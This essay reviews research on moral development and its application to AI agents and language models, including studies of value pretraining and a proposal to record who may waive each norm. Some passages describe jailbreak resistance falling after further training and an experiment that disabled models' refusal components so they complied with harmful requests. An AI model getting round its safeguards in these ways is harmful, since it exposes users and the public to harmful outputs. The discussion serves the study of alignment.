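Nobody seems to have published a study that asks language models Turiel's criterion questions about whether an act would still be wrong without a rule against it, with an authority's permission or in another place. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) used moral offences, such as punching a boy in the face, and conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, but it had people compare explanations written by a computer with ones written by humans. Participants preferred the computer's explanations, by a median of 0.9 points for moral offences and 0.4 for conventional ones on a scale from −5 to +5. This preference doesn't show whether the model would treat permission differently for moral and conventional offences.

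In the closest study, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models use different components to judge moral matters than they use for etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and gave them to 14 fairly small models. They then copied the activity of single components from a model's run on one phrase to its run on the other, to see which components changed the model's verdict.

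The ten components selected in each model for their effect on moral verdicts mattered about as much for verdicts on non-moral norms. Their share of the total effect was the same for moral and non-moral norms when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00) and slightly smaller for moral norms when it did not (0.90). On a separate set of everyday scenarios, removing these components reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when ten random components were removed.

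But the models could tell the kinds of norm apart. When Liga and colleagues asked what a pair was "a matter of", the models' most probable answer matched the human raters' category 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of the eight models examined further, removing information about the category weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent, so the models apparently rely on it slightly.

These results do not count against Turiel's distinction, in models or in people. A child might use a single ability to evaluate hitting and wearing pyjamas to school, and still know that a teacher can permit the pyjamas but not the hitting. To find out whether a model makes this distinction, researchers would have to ask it. They should use invented acts and customs, because Turiel's own examples and the expected answers are in many textbooks. For instance, they could describe a gesture that causes pain in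 one story and only breaks a custom in another, then vary whether a local authority allows it. A model that had only learned that hitting is wrong and pyjamas are a convention could not reuse those answers.

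## Designing agents by stages or by kinds of rule

Some computer scientists think an agent should learn morality in roughly the order that children do. Turiel's work suggests a different approach, in which the agent stores each norm along with the kind of rule it is. A designer could use both approaches, since the first is about how to train an agent and the second is about what it should store.

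### Raising a machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to simulate an adult's. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. Drechsler and Plump (2026) point out in *Formal Raising* that he saw reward and punishment as only part of this education, and thought the teacher might not fully understand what was happening inside the machine.

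Turing chose a child machine because he thought it would be easier to build, and he did not claim that it had to pass through moral stages. Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj proposed such stages in 2008 at a workshop of AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. The table summarises the scheme as set out in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012).

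| Stage | Kind of thinking | How the machine treats others |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | It shows no consistent regard for their rights or feelings. |
| Conventional | Concrete | It understands fairness, law and the Golden Rule, and feels empathy mainly for those like itself. |
| Mature | Formal (abstract) | It works its principles into a system and uses reason to extend its empathy to unfamiliar people. |
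| Enlightened | Reflexive (about its own thinking) | It feels compassion for all sentient beings and is ready to revise its deepest beliefs. |

The kinds of thinking come largely from Piaget. The reasoning about justice comes from Kohlberg and the empathy from Gilligan, and a machine would need to combine the two to reach the mature stage. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that teachers should fit their lessons to the machine's stage. A lecture on justice would be of little use to a machine that had not yet learned to share with its peers, because it could not connect the words with its experience. They planned to have human players teach characters in a virtual world by rewarding and reproaching them and explaining why. Bugaj and Goertzel had similarly argued in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* that nobody should expect an agent to follow a principle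 before it has met many examples of it. The project continued in a 2014 book that includes *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*, in which Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller complained that most works on advanced AI leave ethics to a final summary chapter.

These were plans for machines that did not exist, and Goertzel and Pitt gave a good reason to doubt them. They recommended against copying human motivation because a robot has no parents and no human body, and nobody can predict how human-like motives would work without them. Children also have parents and human bodies when they go through Piaget's and Kohlberg's stages, so if lacking these matters for motives, it may matter for stages too.

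Language models have since learned to discuss justice without any experience of sharing things with others, and most of their answers to moral dilemmas score at Kohlberg's highest stages. Goertzel and Pitt could reply that this is what they meant by words without experience, but stage tests alone cannot show whether they are right.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) keeps the comparison with children but does not rely on stages. He argues that children learn ethics with the same general abilities they use to learn about causes, language and other minds. An infant forms a picture of other people's aims and beliefs to predict what they will do, and that picture later helps her see who got hurt and whether anyone meant it. Language programs have learned much of grammar from large amounts of text without being given the rules, and Railton thinks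 machines could learn to recognise what matters ethically in a similar way. In his view, they could do this without feelings, but they would need enough independence to question an instruction, as three- and four-year-olds question an adult's rule they think harmful or unfair.

Railton also hopes that a machine that learned ethics this way could not easily lose it without becoming less intelligent. As evidence, he cites research in which psychopaths have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves. But he admits that some manipulative people are intelligent and do well by exploiting others' trust. He answers that they depend on a cooperative community they could not have built, which may be true but would not make a manipulative machine any safer.

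### Teaching values early or late

Developers usually teach a language model values only after *pretraining*, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose teaching values from the start of pretraining. They would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I", who reads books and talks to a kind grandfather. They would also order the text from simple to complex, starting with definitions of honesty, moving on to historical cases of corruption, and finishing with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. They presented this as an idea to consider and ran no experiment.

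Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether it helps to start teaching values early. They wrote a constitution (a statement of the values they wanted) and had a language model add short comments based on it to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The comments were in the first person, as if the future assistant were reacting to the text. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another on the same comments only in the final phase, and others without them. All the models then received the same conversational training.

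The larger models had 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on 500 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, the model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. With smaller models and a fifth of the text, these advantages were only about 4 and 7 points. But introducing the comments late worked at least as well against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to do something harmful.

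The early lessons improved the model's choices in the dilemmas only when its later training conversations expressed the same values in the same way. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models further on chemistry texts, all of them became worse at following the constitution, but those taught early still followed it better than the others. Every model's resistance to jailbreaks also fell sharply, but it returned when the researchers mixed in a few of the old safety examples.

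One of their tests counts against Railton's hope. They disabled the part of each model's internal activity that produces refusals, and the models stopped refusing harmful requests but remained as capable as before. This weakened the models' values less than their refusals, so perhaps a deeper sensitivity would be harder to remove. Still, developers cannot assume that a model without its safeguards will also be less intelligent.

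These results are promising but need independent confirmation. Three of the people who had proposed raising models also supervised the experiment. The models were very small by 2026 standards. The researchers measured which option each model assigned a higher probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when asked to answer freely.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared models trained on texts about well-behaved or badly behaved AI throughout pretraining with models that saw them only in the last 9 or 1 per cent. Late insertion had the largest effect, and the researchers concluded that developers may not need to start at the beginning. However, this result came from models tested straight after pretraining, when the late texts were fresh. Minder and colleagues tested their models after conversational training, which could have masked the effect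 of late texts more than that of early ones. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to use both sets of texts in one experiment and test the models before and after later training.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests something closer to a sheltered childhood. Its models saw only safe text at first, for a period ranging from none to all of a 600-billion-token run, before other safety measures started. Starting these measures earlier did not make the models less capable and may even have helped, which removes one practical objection to early teaching. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a large body of work finds that teaching values before the conversational phase can make them more robust.

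These experiments varied when moral teaching began, but none tested whether simple lessons should come before difficult ones. In Minder and colleagues' early version, the documents stayed in their usual order, so a comment on a hard dilemma could come before one on a simple lie. A model can benefit from an early start without needing a sequence like Piaget's or Kohlberg's.

### Must a machine repeat the order?

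Whether a machine should follow the order of children's moral development depends on why children develop in that order. Later stages may build on earlier ones, as multiplication builds on addition. Or the order may mainly reflect the limits of young children, who hear nursery rhymes before they read novels mainly because they can't sit through a novel.

Some of children's moral development seems incidental to learning norms. If young children judge acts by the damage done partly because they struggle to infer intentions, a machine that can already infer intentions doesn't need to repeat that phase. It also doesn't need a period of believing that rules are sacred just because most children go through one under their parents' influence.

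In other parts, as in arithmetic, later steps seem to build on earlier ones. Kohlberg thought that each stage solves problems left by the one before, and Turiel's levels of understanding convention follow a similar pattern. A young woman who values conventions because they help people to coordinate has usually already tried and rejected "that's what people do" and "the teacher says so" as reasons. A machine that learned only her final answer might not learn what was wrong with the earlier ones. Somebody could then persuade it to accept them again, for instance by insisting that an order from the boss settles the matter.

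*MoralityGym* (2026), a test of moral behaviour for artificial agents, suggests that building in developmental principles may make agents more predictable. Language models receive early and late moral lessons at about the same time, because their training text mixes quarrels over toys with essays on justice. A fair experiment therefore has to test the effect of the lessons' order separately from the effect of their content.

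Researchers could train four copies of a model on moral lessons of the same total length. One copy would get the lessons from simple to complex, another in reverse and a third in random order. The fourth would get only the complex lessons, with extra examples to make up the length. If the first three did equally well, order would not matter, and the sequence seen in children would probably reflect their limits. If only the fourth did badly, the simple lessons would matter but not their place in the sequence. If the first did best, stage theories would have some support, unless putting easy lessons first helped just as much in an unrelated subject such as chemistry.

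Testing the models with stage scores would be nearly useless, because models already score close to the top. A better test would use unfamiliar cases, then offer the models bad arguments of the kinds children outgrow and see which models change their answers. The copies should also go through further training on something unrelated, since a model might learn the right answers in any order but forget them more easily if the order was wrong.

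### Recording who may waive a rule

Turiel's theory suggests a design that does not depend on the outcome of that experiment. If an authority can lift some rules but not others, an agent could record who, if anyone, may waive each norm.

Suppose a robot at a school gate reports pupils who break the rules. On a charity day, the head teacher tells it to ignore the uniform rule because the children are coming in pyjamas. Later she tells it to ignore the rule against hitting. The robot should obey the first instruction and refuse the second.

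An agent that stores only how strongly people demand each norm might get this right by luck. Suppose it uses the scale of Malle and colleagues, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), with strength again measured as distance from 0.5. In an invented example, wearing pyjamas has a value of 0.2, hitting 0.02 and obeying the head 0.9. The head's instruction then has a strength of 0.4, so it overrides the uniform rule (0.3) but not the rule against hitting (0.48).

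Now suppose it is school photograph day, when everyone cares much more about uniforms. The value for pyjamas drops to 0.05 and the uniform rule's strength is now 0.45, so the robot reports a girl whom the head has excused because her uniform is in the wash. The next day, the head tells the robot to ignore a boy who lightly shoves smaller children. If light shoves have a value of 0.15, the rule against them has a strength of only 0.35, and the robot obeys. It gets both cases wrong because it treats permission as a weight to set against the rule. The head's permission should cancel the uniform rule however much people care about it, and should not affect the rule against shoving.

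A record of waivers for the school might look like this:

| Norm | Who may waive it |
|---|---|
| Wear the uniform | The head teacher |
| Don't take another pupil's bicycle | The pupil who owns it |
| Don't pass on a pupil's medical details | The pupil's parents |
| Don't hit anyone | Nobody at the gate; in a boxing lesson, the boxers themselves, within the rules |

Malle and colleagues list six properties of norms, but none of them records who may waive a norm. A designer could get the same result from their "context sensitivity" property by treating "the head has allowed it" as part of the context. But the robot would then have to learn separately, for every norm, whether that context makes a difference. This is the information in the right-hand column of the table, and the robot would have no specific property for recording it.

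Drechsler and Plump give each norm a priority number and separately mark some rules as hard, meaning that the program may not trade them against others. Their program compares possible actions from the highest priority downwards, and the first difference decides which action it chooses. In their example, protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so the program lies to an attacker who asks where somebody is. No number of lies can outweigh a life, which avoids one danger of summing penalties. The program checks hard rules before comparing priorities, and rejects any action that breaks one if it has an alternative that doesn't.

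Marking the rule against hitting as hard would make the robot refuse the head's second instruction. But that would not help with the bicycle, which the owner can lend but the head can't. If the rule against taking things is hard, the owner's permission should still lift it, and if it isn't, the head's wishes might outweigh it. The program could avoid this problem only if the description of the situation it was given already excluded borrowing with the owner's permission from taking. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantees hold only if that description is right.

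Recording waivers would also limit what an impostor could gain. Someone who convinced the robot he was the head teacher could get pupils excused from wearing ties, but could not get it to overlook an assault, because the real head couldn't either.

The main difficulty is deciding what to write in the record. Californian children thought a teacher could permit the use of first names, but the village children Nisan questioned did not. The adults surveyed by Kelly, Stich and their colleagues disagreed about whether a teacher may spank a disruptive pupil. Pupils at the same school can also disagree. Most see a rule about headwear as part of the uniform, but a Sikh boy may regard his turban as a duty that no head teacher can lift.

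Turiel's theory can't settle such cases, because it describes how people sort rules, not who is right when they disagree. The designer could at least have the robot store whose view each entry represents, and ask when the views conflict. Drechsler and Plump's program already reports when its norms do not favour one action over another, and a robot could do the same when it can't determine who may waive a norm. Until it gets an answer, it should usually assume that nobody may waive a rule against hurting people. Wrongly assuming this would annoy the head teacher, but the opposite mistake could leave a child injured. The robot would still need exceptions for cases such as a school nurse giving injections, which it would otherwise report.

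### Rules and reasons

A robot that knew why a rule existed could often work out who may waive it. School uniforms help a school to run in the way its staff have chosen, so the staff can waive the uniform rule. The head teacher can't waive the rule against hitting in the same way, because hitting hurts the person hit even if the head allows it. Knowing the reason for a rule would also help the robot in situations that nobody foresaw. If it knew that pupils mustn't run in the corridor because they might collide, it would have some idea how to apply the rule in a fire.

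Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes this approach for the most part. It explains its values and relies largely on the model's judgment to apply them. But it also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, which Claude must keep to even if it cannot answer an argument for breaking them. Other norms resemble entries in the waiver table. For example, a company that builds a product on Claude may restrict it to certain subjects, but may not have it deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks.

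The absolute prohibitions exist because people can argue with reasons. A boy who wants to hit his brother can tell the robot that it won't hurt, and a robot that rules out hitting only because it hurts may accept this. An absolute prohibition is harder to argue around, but it will sometimes be wrong in cases its writers didn't think of. It therefore makes sense to keep such prohibitions for acts where a wrong exception would be disastrous and a wrong refusal would do little harm.

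Parents who explain the effects of misbehaviour tend to have children who internalise rules better, but this does not show that explanations help a language model. When Minder and colleagues included reasons for refusal in the comments in their pretraining text, the model made safer choices in the dilemmas but followed the constitution less well and gave in to more jailbreaks. That would fit the idea that reasons help with new cases and make a model easier to argue with. However, they tested this only on the smaller models, whose choices in the dilemmas hardly differed between the main methods, so the safer choices may be due to chance.

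Another of their variations suggests that a model needs more than the reasons. When the comments were in the third person, the model followed the constitution hardly better than a model that had seen no comments. If those comments gave much the same reasons, presenting them as the assistant's own thoughts made a difference. The early model also kept citing parts of the constitution that the researchers had removed from its later training, at about a fifth of the usual rate. So something it learned from the comments carried over, but citing a part doesn't show that the model understood the reason for it.

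A cleaner test would teach two copies of a model the same rules, one with reasons and the other with neutral text of equal length. Researchers would then test both on cases where the reason for a rule favours breaking it, such as a corridor on fire or a shove that pushes a child out of the way of a car. They should also include false reasons for breaking a rule, like the boy's claim that it won't hurt. They could conclude that explanation generalises better only if the copy taught with reasons made the right exceptions and rejected the false reasons.
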